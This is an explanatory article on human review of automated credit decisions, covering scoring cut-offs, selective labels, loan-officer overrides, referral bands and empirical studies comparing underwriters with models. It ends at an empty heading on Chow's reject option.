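# Human review of automated credit decisions

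## How automated credit decisions work and where people enter them

In an automated credit decision, a computer system approves or refuses an application for a loan, credit card or similar product by applying rules and a statistical model to data about the applicant. Lenders in the United States introduced credit scoring in the 1950s. According to Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024), a good-practice guide for community lenders in the United Kingdom, scoring has been the main decision tool in British consumer credit since the mid-1990s. The guide suggests that a lender granting several hundred loans a month, with several years of customer data, can expect to automate most of its decisions, possibly 90 per cent or more.

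Some lenders automate the whole decision. For example, the fintech platform audited in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) approves and prices unsecured personal loans with no human intervention. At other lenders, people make decisions with a model's advice, handle uncertain cases, monitor the system, or review a refusal when the applicant objects. What a reviewer can contribute depends on when they enter the process.

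### One application, from form to outcome

Fair4All Finance works through several applications to a fictional lender, the All Welcome Credit Union, which makes unsecured loans of £1,000 to £15,000. One applicant has an income of £47,000 and asks for £4,500.

The credit union first verifies the applicant's identity and checks for fraud. It then buys a report from a credit reference agency, a company that pools repayment records from many lenders. The report covers six years of balances and arrears on the applicant's other borrowing, as well as court judgments, insolvencies, recent credit searches and the agency's credit score. The credit union adds its own account history and, with the applicant's permission, bank data on their income and spending. A separate affordability check, which tests whether the applicant can repay without getting into difficulty, usually comes later.

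This applicant's file is mostly good. They missed a mortgage payment eight months ago and have been up to date since. Their three other credit agreements are in order and their score is 670, but they have used 96 per cent of the limits on their credit cards and similar accounts.

The system now applies the policy rules, which are fixed conditions with fixed consequences. The credit union has 21. Thirteen refuse the application outright, for instance if the applicant is bankrupt or wants to borrow more than half of their income. Seven refer it to a person, and the last approves all remaining applications. Refusal takes priority over referral, so an application that meets both kinds of rule is refused without a person reading it. Another applicant in the guide has a score of 553 and has used 84 per cent of their limits. Either fact alone would send the case to an underwriter (the employee who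 assesses applications by hand), but a court judgment for £1,750 and an oversized loan request trigger refusal first.

Some of the rules use the credit score, a number that summarises how likely an applicant is to repay. To build a scoring model, analysts take a large sample of past loans and estimate a weight for each item of information, based on how borrowers with that feature repaid. The model combines the weights that apply to a new applicant, and by convention a higher score means lower risk. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's manual whose text dates from 2007, explains that the score by itself only ranks people. To estimate the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay as agreed, the lender has to count how many past borrowers in each score range defaulted. Many lenders record a default when a borrower falls three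 months behind within the first year. Fair4All Finance notes that a score of 600 may correspond to a default rate of 10 per cent at one lender and 15 per cent at another.

The credit union refuses applicants who score below 550, where past default rates exceeded 11 per cent. It refers those in the referral band, between 551 and 625, to an underwriter. Past default rates there ran from 9 to 11 per cent, and the credit union can accept up to 10 per cent. The applicant's score of 670 is well above this band, but the application still goes to an underwriter because a separate rule refers anyone who has used between 81 and 100 per cent of their credit limits. The credit union's records show a default rate below 10 per cent for that group, but it refers them to make sure that lending more to people so close to their limits is responsible.

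### The cut-off and its two errors

The cut-off is the score or probability at which the automatic outcome changes from approval to refusal. A lender that wants each loan at least to break even can derive it from two amounts. In one of Fair4All Finance's examples a repaid loan earns £100 on average and a defaulted loan loses £400. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × £100 − *p* × £400 = £100 − £500*p*,

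which is positive as long as *p* is below 0.2. In general, with a gain *G* on a repaid loan and a loss *L* on a defaulted one, the break-even probability is *G* / (*G* + *L*). Other aims move the line. The guide describes a lender that maximises profit by stopping at a score of 668, but could go down to 593 and still keep defaults across its whole loan book under 5 per cent. It might lend to the people in between for social benefit, at a loss.

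Wherever a lender sets the cut-off, it will lend to some people who default and mistakenly refuse some who would have repaid. Raising the cut-off reduces bad loans but increases mistaken refusals. Because a bad loan usually costs the lender more than a mistaken refusal, the lender is better off refusing many people who would have repaid to avoid a few defaults.

The guide's example lender examined about 5,300 past loans and calculated that it loses money wherever the default rate exceeds 7.5 per cent, which implies that one default wipes out the profit on about twelve repaid loans. It therefore set the cut-off score at 668. Rejecting applicants below that score makes commercial sense in every score range, but it is the wrong decision for most of the individuals excluded. Applied to those past loans, the cut-off would have kept out 362 borrowers who defaulted within a year and 2,296 who did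 not.

### Why mistaken refusals leave no trace

Those 2,296 people can be counted only because the lender had already lent to them, so this count is no longer possible once the cut-off is in force. The table gives the default rates in Fair4All Finance's example before the lender introduced the cut-off and a couple of years afterwards.

| Credit score | Default rate before | Default rate afterwards |
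|---|---|---|
| 405 or less | 20.0% | unknown |
| 406–490 | 15.4% | unknown |
| 491–558 | 13.1% | unknown |
| 559–592 | 10.6% | unknown |
| 593–667 | 9.2% | unknown |
| 668–722 | 7.4% | 10.1% |
| 723–768 | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| 769–808 | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| 809–883 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 884 or more | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Bad loans show up in the arrears figures. The lender can see that loans to people scoring 668–722 have become unprofitable, so it raises the cut-off to 723. If people scoring 640, whom it rejects, had meanwhile become safer, its repayment records would not show this directly. The lender would have to guess from the behaviour of people with higher scores.

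Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for cases that an earlier decision selected. Outcomes can be missing for most of the population. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied the lender Monedo, which had historically accepted only 20 to 40 per cent of its applicants. More records of accepted applicants would not supply the missing outcomes. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives an example that also applies to lending. Suppose a lender sees outcomes for a quarter of applicants, and half of those applicants default. One model predicts that everybody repays, and another that everybody defaults. Both are wrong on half of the visible records, so which is better overall depends entirely on the three quarters of applicants whose outcomes the lender cannot see.

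Models look better than they are when lenders test them only on applicants they accepted. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that did this. The test predicted a default rate of about 1 per cent among approved loans, but the true rate on new applications was about 21 per cent. The gap was so wide because of the simulated population. The error was smaller but still substantial on a rare set of real loans that Monedo had approved at random. On a common scale of ranking accuracy, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ordering, testing on accepted loans alone missed the true value by about 0.12, compared with about 0.01 for a method that also gave refused applicants estimated outcomes.

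Lenders call such estimates for refused applicants "reject inference." Approving people at random would give better evidence, but the FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to likely defaulters just to improve a model. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) instead examines how refused mortgage applicants repaid their credit cards, car loans and other borrowing. A lender can learn little this way about applicants who have no other borrowing.

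Ordinary lending records are a weak test of whether human reviewers improve on models. When an underwriter approves someone below the cut-off, the lender observes a repayment it would otherwise not have seen. But the underwriter chose that person for reasons outside the model's data, so the result is little evidence of how others with the same score would repay. When an underwriter turns down someone the model would have approved, the lender has no repayment record with which to check the underwriter's judgment.

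### Four positions for a human reviewer

In decision support, a person decides every application with the model's output in view. A loan officer would see the applicant's score of 670, the credit report and the high card balances, probably with a recommendation to approve, and could follow the recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. American supervisors call an override high-side when the officer refuses an applicant who scores above the cut-off and low-side when the officer approves one who scores below it. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* also warns of a legal risk, because officers who override inconsistently may treat similar applicants differently on prohibited grounds.

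Under referral, people decide only the cases that the rules send them. In the guide's example, the underwriter has the applicant's full file and the reason for the referral, and asks the applicant about the card balances. The applicant explains that they have been paying for an extension to a property they rent out, that the loan will cover the final works, and that both their spending and their rental income should improve once it is finished next month. The underwriter asks for proof, receives land registry documents and a photograph of the nearly completed building, and grants the loan. None of this was in the model's data. Lenders call it soft information, and it is the main reason for involving a person. The underwriter cannot change the rule that produced the referral, and for a loan above £7,500 a more senior colleague would have to review the case or approve the decision. Some lenders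 also label each case "refer to decline" or "refer to accept", so the underwriter begins with a presumption. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a German case study, describes the same division of labour as a traffic light, with risk analysts deciding the yellow cases.

Decision support and referral both put a human in the loop, because a person must act before the individual decision takes effect. A supervisor is on the loop: the system decides by itself, while the supervisor monitors it and can intervene or stop it. The supervisor would probably never open this applicant's file or hear about the extension. Supervisors work with default rates by score range, numbers of referrals and counts of overrides, and they can change the rules for everyone. At the lender in the table, moving the cut-off from 668 to 723 changes the outcome from approval to refusal for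 every applicant who scores 670. Supervisors can also catch faults that don't show up in a single file. Read literally, the credit union's rules refuse scores below 550 and refer scores from 551, so an applicant who scores exactly 550 and triggers no other rule gets automatic approval. But supervisors may see problems late, because a default rate measured over twelve months describes lending decisions that are already a year old.

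In the last position, a person reconsiders a refusal at the applicant's request. If the applicant had used 104 per cent of their credit limits, a refusal rule would have applied and no underwriter would have asked about the building work. If the applicant then contested the decision, the credit union would pass the case to a senior underwriter, who would have the file, the reason for the refusal and anything the applicant added. It is not entirely clear how much this person can change. Fair4All Finance says that the review must be completely independent of the automated process and must not rubber-stamp the original decision. Under its model appeals procedure, the reviewer makes a fresh assessment when a low score caused the refusal. When a policy rule caused it, the reviewer confirms that the system applied the rule correctly, and the procedure names high use of credit limits as an example.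 A reviewer who did only that would uphold the refusal without considering the building work.

European law covers these arrangements in both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out that passage in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case that began when a lender refused a loan after negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The issue under the GDPR is therefore whether a person really took part in the individual decision. Where the regulation allows a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the applicant has explicitly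 consented, the applicant can still demand human intervention, meaning that a person at the lender reconsiders the decision. The AI Act concerns whether people can understand, monitor, override and stop the system. A lender that supervises its system well but has no underwriters deciding individual applications might therefore do well under the AI Act and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

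## Decision support: what loan officers add to a model's recommendation

In decision support, a person decides every application, but lenders differ in how far they let that person depart from the model. In the freest arrangement, the model recommends and the officer decides. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender that works this way with small businesses. Its model recommends approval or denial and, even when it recommends denial, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides all four.

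Other lenders let the officer adjust the model's output within a set range, for instance by raising or lowering a credit limit. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested a slider of this kind. The narrowest arrangement is a veto, which allows only high-side overrides. The officer can refuse an application the model would approve, but cannot approve one it would refuse.

These arrangements give officers different chances to help or do harm. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £400, so the lender breaks even when the probability of default is 20 per cent. Suppose the model estimates this probability at 22 per cent for one group of applicants, whom it refuses, and 18 per cent for another, whom it approves. A telephone call then lets the officer split each group into halves, one with a probability ten points below the group's average and the other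 ten points above it. The officer approves the safer half and refuses the other. The table compares the expected profit per applicant, averaged over the whole group, with the result for an officer who picks half the group at random.

| Model's estimate of default | Model alone | Officer with useful information | Officer choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | £0 | £20 | −£5 |
| 18% | £10 | £30 | £5 |

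An officer who can only veto loans could change the result in the second row but not in the first, because the model has already refused the applicants in the first. The figures also leave out the officer's pay. On loans this small, a half-hour conversation could easily cost more than the £20 it adds.

### Why officers might do better or worse than the model

Officers can improve on a model if they have soft information. The officers in Chen and colleagues' study recorded comments when they approved loans. One noted that an applicant with a pending court case was the plaintiff. Another wrote that an applicant's son was willing to help pay the interest. The lender's model drew on more than 20,000 variables, including credit registry data and records of personal spending, but officers learned facts like these in conversation.

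A model also learns from past loans, so it may mislead a lender when conditions change abruptly. Khoei's *When Models Fail* finds that car lenders still differ widely in how much of their underwriting they automate. This risk may be one reason.

But officers may misread what they learn. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman) contrasts research in which soft information improves loan decisions with research in which people's biases stop them from interpreting it properly. Officers are also inconsistent with one another. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines a Chinese lender whose computer system assigned business borrowers to officers at random. Each officer therefore had, on average, the same mix of borrowers, yet some regularly granted larger loans than others.

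Officers' attention is limited too, especially when a file contains dozens of figures, so they may rely on the recommendation even when their own information contradicts it, a form of automation bias. Pay can also distort decisions, because an officer whose bonus depends on the number of approvals benefits immediately from approving a doubtful loan, while the default may come a year later. Finally, an officer who speaks to an applicant learns about their accent, family and home town as well as their finances, and may favour or penalise them for these personal details.

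### An experiment that gave lenders more discretion

Costello and colleagues ran their experiment with Credit2B, an American company that pools payment records from suppliers. They studied trade credit to businesses, not loans to consumers. In trade credit, a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later, without interest. The supplier can mainly vary how much each customer may owe. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers. Credit2B used a neural network, a model that learns patterns from many examples, to score each customer from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of paying on time. It then converted the score into a recommended credit line.

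On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider on each customer's page, initially set to the recommended credit line. It instructed them to move the slider right for a higher limit, or left for a lower one, if they had private information that justified the change. The other suppliers still saw a single fixed number. Random assignment mattered because suppliers that choose to rely on judgment may already have better-informed staff.

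The control group could still depart from the recommendation. Some suppliers required their credit staff to follow it strictly, while others allowed small deviations, or larger ones with a senior manager's approval. Many suppliers needed a Credit2B report on file to approve credit. The slider changed the limit in that report, so staff could use their judgment and still meet this requirement. Both groups had the model's advice, so the experiment compared staff who could easily depart from it with staff whose discretion was more restricted.

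Among suppliers with the slider, the gap between actual lending and the model's recommended amounts grew by 18 per cent more than in the control group. Their total lending did not change measurably, so they were moving credit from some customers to others. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. They seem to have used their private information mainly to find customers the model had undervalued, whereas much of the earlier research had concentrated on how such information helps lenders avoid bad borrowers.

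To test whether these choices were good, Costello and colleagues weighted each customer's later payment record by the credit it had received in December. A supplier did well on this measure if it had shifted credit towards customers who then paid on time. Late payment fell by 13 per cent more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The slider group's loans also became less likely to go to a collection agency, and their customers' average credit score rose by 2 to 3 points more on a separate 100-point scale.

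The improvement came mainly from private companies that had no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For publicly listed customers, and for private companies with a social media presence, the model did as well without the extra discretion. Little public information existed about the private companies without accounts, but suppliers dealt with them regularly and could learn about them from orders, visits and conversations. In one recorded comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had allowed 45 days for payment from the start.

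Discretion made payment worse among customers who bought from many competing suppliers. Some suppliers may have deliberately accepted more risk to win business, since orders to suppliers with the slider grew by 68 per cent more than orders to the control group. But Costello and colleagues could measure only each supplier's total orders, so they could not check whether the riskier customers were the ones buying more.

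The experiment has other weaknesses. It followed payments for only two months after the December credit decisions. The system did not save the slider movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. They did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely. They chose the groups from existing theories of lending and checked them with an algorithm that searches for differences between groups. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

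### An experiment that replaced underwriters

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared human underwriters with a fully automated system. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States launched the system in 2013 and ran it alongside its underwriters. Each application had an equal chance of going to the system or to a person. About 2 million applications, from some 4,000 dealerships in 40 states, led to 140,000 loans. The system's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate.

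Both of these are relative differences. In results Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, the underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 per cent, and the machine's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, which implies that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted. This was a high-risk market, and the same relative improvement would prevent far fewer defaults at a lender with mostly safe borrowers.

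The machine's loans also had an average interest rate 0.44 percentage points higher, so the extra profit did not come entirely from better predictions. After adjusting for the borrower, the car, the dealer and the loan terms, the difference in rates was still about 0.3 points.

Many of the loans were still running when Jansen and colleagues measured profit, so they used a model to predict later defaults on those loans. This adds some uncertainty to the machine's advantage of 2.7 percentage points across the whole sample, but probably does not explain it. On roughly 19,000 loans whose outcomes they could observe in full, the advantage was 2.5 points.

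Underwriters performed about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. Jansen and colleagues defined a complex loan as one whose outcome was hard to predict, measured by the expected size of the error in forecasting default. A short credit history or a low income could make a loan complex. The machine's profit advantage was about 4.2 percentage points for borrowers with both a low credit score and high debts relative to income, compared with 1.8 points for all other borrowers.

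The underwriters' incentives also seem to have mattered. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125 per cent of the car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Dealers auctioned their customers' loans to competing lenders, so an underwriter who wanted to win a risky loan had a reason to keep it just under that limit, where they could offer a lower rate.

The records fit this account. Underwriters were more likely than the machine to fund loans just below 125 per cent. The borrowers they funded in this range had weaker credit scores and higher debts, but received lower interest rates. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points (38 per cent) lower than the underwriters'. The machine's better arithmetic alone would not explain why the gap was so wide there.

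### Officers with no model to consult

Liu's study helps to separate what officers know from how well they use the file. The lender made unsecured loans averaging about 55,000 yuan ($8,000) to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. Interest rates were practically fixed, so the officer's main decision was how much to lend. Officers had no algorithmic recommendation. They saw 70 items of coded information, including credit records and accounts, as well as photographs of the business. They could also telephone the borrower, relatives or colleagues, and did so in about half of cases.

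Liu trained a machine-learning model on part of the data and tested it on other loans. For each month, the method ranked borrowers by predicted risk and reassigned the loan sizes that officers had granted, giving the largest loan to the safest borrower, the next largest to the second safest, and so on. No borrower could receive more than they had requested. The lender would have lent roughly the same total, but its estimated profit would have risen from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent of the money lent.

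When Liu repeated the exercise with ordinary linear regression, which adds up a weight for each item, the profit was only 13.5 per cent, less than the officers achieved. The stronger model could detect combinations of items, such as an educational background that predicted repayment in one industry but not in another. Traditional scorecards also add up weighted items, so Liu's result does not mean that every formula would beat an experienced officer.

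Much of the officers' weakness came from how they handled recorded data. After splitting categories such as industry into separate variables, Liu counted 205 items. Of these, 147 were useful to the machine-learning model, while the officers' decisions reflected only between 25 and 56. The officers also overreacted to alarming accounting figures, such as a large drop in cash flow, and gave those borrowers smaller loans than their overall risk justified. This bias was no smaller among more experienced officers.

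But the same figures prompted officers to investigate. They spent 13 per cent more time on borrowers with an alarming item in their accounts, and the soft information they gathered was more useful in those cases. Liu could not observe this information directly, so he built a separate model of each officer's habits, predicted the loan size the officer would choose from the file alone, and treated the difference from the actual loan as soft information. This difference also includes mood and chance, but it still predicted profit. Moving from the lower quarter of the range to the upper quarter was associated with a profit rate about 1.5 points higher.

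The lender never used Liu's model to make loans. The estimated profits depend on assumptions about how borrowers would have repaid a different amount, and they cover only people whom officers had already approved. In a further simulation, Liu trained the model on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information, and it did better than either the officers or the original model alone. This is some evidence for combining officers' knowledge with a model, although the model captured that knowledge by imitating the officers' past work, and the officers did not review new recommendations.

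### When officers add profit to a recommendation

At the lender in Chen and colleagues' study, loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and a fully automated system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses. The system rejected so many applications that the company could not grow as it wanted, so it hired new officers and gave them the final decision, partly to approve applicants the model refused.

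The model had recommended denial for 61 per cent of the loans that officers approved in 2024. Officers also offered better terms than the model did. Their average loan was about 162,000 yuan at 14.5 per cent interest over 25 months, while the model's average proposal was 127,000 yuan at 18.2 per cent over 17 months.

Chen and colleagues analysed about 18,500 of these loans. They compared the profit on each with an estimate of the profit from lending to the same borrower on the model's terms. If the model had proposed half the amount, for example, they halved the money lent and repaid, and calculated interest at the model's rate. On average, officers' decisions reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent. The median effect was practically zero, and officers added profit in 52 per cent of cases. A few large losses pulled the average down.

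The table shows how the officers' contribution differed between loans with a given feature and other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent. Some figures are converted from the relative effects that Chen and colleagues reported.

| Feature of the loan or decision | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer recorded support from the borrower's family | +0.9 |
| Officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
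| Officer wrote long comments | +0.5 |
| Existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.2 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.4 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same home town | −1.1 |
| Officer had fewer approvals than colleagues | −0.7 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |
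| Officer approved the loan in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 |

Soft information helped most when officers overrode a denial, which makes sense because an officer who agrees with the model needs no extra reason to approve. Overriding was also harder work, and complex cases and inexperience hurt performance more on these loans. When the researchers considered all the features together, the ones they linked to limited attention explained the most about officers' performance.

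That last finding depends heavily on one feature, whether the borrower had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues treated other loans as a sign of a complex application, but they may also be a sign of risk. Officers generally lent more than the model proposed, so a default usually caused a larger loss under their terms. A feature that predicts default could therefore make officers look worse even if complexity did not confuse them.

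In July 2024 the company changed its evaluation of officers to give equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their approvals over the previous 12 months. After this, soft information added more value, and home-town ties and Friday-afternoon decisions did less harm. Pressure from colleagues' approval numbers remained a problem, and fatigue and complexity did more harm, perhaps because officers were now trying to judge quality as well as approve quickly. These comparisons are between two halves of one year, so other changes in the business may have contributed.

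The average loss of 0.5 per cent does not measure what the company lost by using officers instead of full automation. The model would have denied most of these loans, but the calculation still assumes it would have made a profit on them, at an interest rate the borrower might have rejected. If the loans the model would have denied were profitable, the officers earned money that full automation would have missed, unless the company could have lent the same funds to somebody else. Chen and colleagues also had no records of applications that officers refused, so they could not tell how often officers turned away good borrowers whom the model had recommended.

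### Why the results differ

The car-loan experiment compared people doing the whole job with a machine doing it, so the 10.2 per cent gain from automation does not measure how much is lost when an underwriter can override a good model. In the slider experiment, every supplier already had the model's score, and some could change its recommendation more easily than others. The slider's success therefore does not imply that suppliers would do better without the score.

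The decision-makers also had different information. Discretion helped with difficult cases in trade credit, whereas underwriters in car lending did worst on difficult cases. A small private company might be hard to assess from Credit2B's data but familiar to a supplier that had dealt with it for years. A car buyer with a short credit history was hard for anyone to assess, and the underwriters, who received applications through dealerships, probably had little additional knowledge to make up for the missing data. An uncertain prediction is a reason to involve a person only if that person has, or can obtain, information that reduces the uncertainty.

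The officers in Liu's study could obtain such information, but they used the data they already had poorly. A model's recommendation should help with this. The officers in Chen and colleagues' study had both a recommendation and a conversation with the applicant, yet their average contribution was slightly negative on the researchers' measure. Their employer wanted more approvals and paid them partly for volume, which may have offset some of the benefit. The suppliers also had mixed aims, because a customer who paid late could still be valuable.

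The studies also measure success over different periods. Paying on time within two months is a much weaker test than repaying a car loan over several years. Suppliers may have increased credit for some customers who later had trouble paying.

Together, the results support giving officers discretion when they have relevant knowledge that the model lacks, have enough time to use it, and are not paid based only on approvals. The results give less support to having an officer reconsider every file using the same data as the model. None of the studies randomly assigned consumer loan applications to a model alone or to a model with an officer, which would be the most direct test of decision support in that market.

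### Discretion, race and the people refused

Officers' discretion may also affect who gets credit, and research from the United States suggests that automation can narrow racial gaps. Jansen and colleagues cite studies by Bartlett and co-authors (2019) and D'Acunto and co-authors (2020) as evidence that algorithmic lenders discriminate less against customers. Howell and co-authors (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, examined the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders made pandemic loans to small businesses. Small banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their lending. The effect was larger in places with more racial animosity, which suggests prejudice among the people who previously handled applications.

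The pandemic loans were unusual because the federal government guaranteed them. Banks had little need to predict who would repay, so automation mostly removed people from the process. In ordinary lending, a model also has to estimate risk, and it may learn from data that reflect earlier discrimination or give less information about some groups than others. Removing a prejudiced officer does not correct the model's errors, but an officer who asks the right questions could sometimes do so, for example by finding steady rent payments missing from the credit file. The evidence from guaranteed loans cannot show whether removing officers' prejudice would matter more than losing their corrections at a lender that bears its own losses.

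Profit and default figures do not show whether an officer has refused people who would have repaid. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 of 100 applicants would repay. An officer approves 50 people from the first group and 25 from the second, all of whom repay. The lender has no defaults and appears to have excellent judgment. But the officer also refused 10 people from the first group and 35 from the second who would have repaid. These mistakes do not appear in the repayment records because the records cover only approved applicants, which is known as the selective labels problem.

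If approved borrowers from one group default less often than those from another, the lender may be holding that group to a higher standard. But the group may also include more very safe borrowers, which would lower its default rate even under the same standard. Average default rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because unequal treatment would show up among applicants near the approval cutoff.

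Higher profit may come at borrowers' expense. The car lender's machine charged more on average than its underwriters, and the officers in Chen and colleagues' study charged less than the model proposed. That study's measure counts an interest reduction as a loss of value if the borrower would have repaid anyway, although the borrower gets a cheaper loan. To judge whether discretion is fair to applicants, a lender would have to compare approvals, refusals and prices for similar applicants from different groups, and find some evidence of how the refused applicants would have repaid.

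## Sending borderline applications to a person

Referring only unclear applications to a person saves the lender from paying someone to read every file, but the lender has to define in advance which applications are unclear. Lenders often call these applications borderline, which can mean that the score is close to the cut-off, that the model has little relevant data because the applicant's file is thin or unusual, or that a person is likely to decide the case better than the model would.

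### What makes a case worth referring

A lender that earns €300 on a repaid loan and loses €2,700 on a defaulted one breaks even when the probability of default is 10 per cent. An office worker with a long credit history applies, and the model puts the probability at exactly 10 per cent, right at the cut-off. The estimate is reliable because thousands of past borrowers had almost the same file. The lender expects to make nothing whether it approves or refuses, so an underwriter who reads the same file and learns nothing new will do no better than choosing at random. Referring the case would only add the cost of the underwriter's time.

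Now suppose the applicant is a recent graduate whose only credit record is a card opened four months ago. The model again estimates a 10 per cent probability of default, but this is an average across applicants with such short records, half of whom have a probability of 5 per cent and half 15 per cent. The lender would make €150 on each of the safer applicants and lose €150 on each of the riskier ones, so approving them all still earns nothing on average, and the uncertainty does not change the best automatic decision.

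If an underwriter could tell the two groups apart, perhaps from payslips and rent payments, the lender would approve only the safer half and earn an average of €75 per application, before paying for the underwriter's time. An underwriter who saw only the four-month record could not tell them apart. If the two groups had default probabilities of 25 and 35 per cent, separating them would be pointless because the lender would refuse both.

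The underwriters in Jansen and colleagues' experiment did worst on complex loans. A model's difficulty with a case is therefore weak evidence that a person will do better.

A person can also be useful when the score is far from the cut-off and the file is complete. Suppose the model estimates a 20 per cent probability of default because the credit report includes a court judgment, but the judgment was against someone else with the same name. Nothing in the data looks uncertain, but a telephone call could reveal the mistake. HIIG recorded a less extreme case in its German interviews. An adviser had assumed that his bank could not offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually. Parental leave lowers a family's income for a while, and a person can ask when the parents will return to work.

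The only sufficient reason to refer an application to a person is the prospect of a better decision. A score near the cut-off strengthens the case for referral because even modest new information can change the outcome. A thin credit file also strengthens it if the reviewer can get the missing information.

### The referral rule

If a lender gains *g* on a repaid loan and loses *L* on a defaulted one, and the probability of default is *p*, automatic approval earns (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. Automatic refusal earns nothing, so the cut-off is at *p* = *g* / (*g* + *L*), as in the first section.

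Suppose a review costs *c*. The reviewer approves a share *a* of the applicants who would repay and refuses a share *b* of those who would default. The expected profit from referring an application is then

(1 − *p*)*ag* − *p*(1 − *b*)*L* − *c*.

The first term is the profit on good borrowers whom the reviewer approves, and the second is the loss on bad borrowers whom the reviewer lets through. The lender should refer the application when this total exceeds the better of the two automatic outcomes, max(0, (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*). Solving for *p* gives the edges of the referral band:

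lower edge = ((1 − *a*)*g* + *c*) / ((1 − *a*)*g* + *bL*)

upper edge = (*ag* − *c*) / (*ag* + (1 − *b*)*L*)

Suppose *g* = €300, *L* = €2,700, a review costs €20, and the reviewer approves 70 per cent of good borrowers and refuses 50 per cent of bad ones. The band then runs from about 7.6 to 12.2 per cent. The table gives the expected profit per application, rounded to the nearest euro.

| Probability of default | Approve automatically | Refuse automatically | Refer to a person | Gain from referral |
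|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | €120 | €0 | €96 | −€24 |
| 8% | €60 | €0 | €65 | €5 |
| 10% | €0 | €0 | €34 | €34 |
| 12% | −€60 | €0 | €3 | €3 |
| 14% | −€120 | €0 | −€28 | −€28 |

The gain is always largest at the cut-off. There, good borrowers are worth 0.9 × €300 = €270 per application and bad borrowers cost 0.1 × €2,700, which is also €270. The reviewer keeps a share *a* of the first amount and loses a share 1 − *b* of the second, so the gain is

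€270 × (*a* + *b* − 1) − *c*.

The quantity *a* + *b* − 1 is the share of good borrowers the reviewer approves minus the share of bad borrowers they approve. It is zero for a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin. In the example it is 0.2, which is worth €54, or €34 after the cost of the review.

With a slightly weaker reviewer, no applications are worth referring. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.45, the difference between the approval rates for good and bad borrowers falls to 0.05. Even at the cut-off, that is worth only €13.50, which is less than the €20 cost. Referral is worthwhile at this cost only if the reviewer approves good borrowers at a rate at least 7.4 percentage points higher than bad ones.

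Better information widens the band quickly. A reviewer who could recognise 90 per cent of good borrowers and 90 per cent of bad ones would be worth consulting on any application with an estimate between about 2 and 46 per cent. So it makes sense to check the court judgment at 20 per cent but automatically refuse another applicant with the same estimate. Using one band for everyone makes sense only if reviewers can learn about as much from one file as from another.

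### What the calculation leaves out

The rule assumes that *a* and *b* do not vary with *p*, but they probably do. At a default probability of 14 per cent, even the applicants who would repay tend to have weak files, so a reviewer may refuse more of them. If reviewers follow the score, they approve everyone below the cut-off and refuse everyone above it. Then *a* + *b* − 1 is zero throughout the band and the lender loses €20 on every referral. A lender should therefore estimate *a* and *b* separately for different score ranges and different reasons for referral.

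Delay also reduces the gain from review. Suppose one in ten of the good borrowers whom the reviewer approves has already accepted another lender's offer, while the bad borrowers, who have fewer alternatives, are still waiting. The effective value of *a* drops from 0.7 to 0.63, and the gain at the cut-off falls from €34 to about €15.

The calculation also assumes that the lender can always buy reviewers' time for €20. If the lender has too few underwriters to review the whole band, it should start with the applications that offer the largest gain per minute of review. For example, a review that gains €15 in ten minutes should come before one that gains €34 in forty minutes.

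When all reviews take equally long, a shortage works like an increase in *c*, and the band shrinks towards the cut-off from both sides. Adding €17 to the cost in the example narrows the band to between 8.8 and 11.1 per cent, half its previous width. If applications are spread evenly over the band, the lender does half as many reviews but keeps three quarters of the gain, because the cases it drops are those that benefited least from review.

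### Chow's reject option

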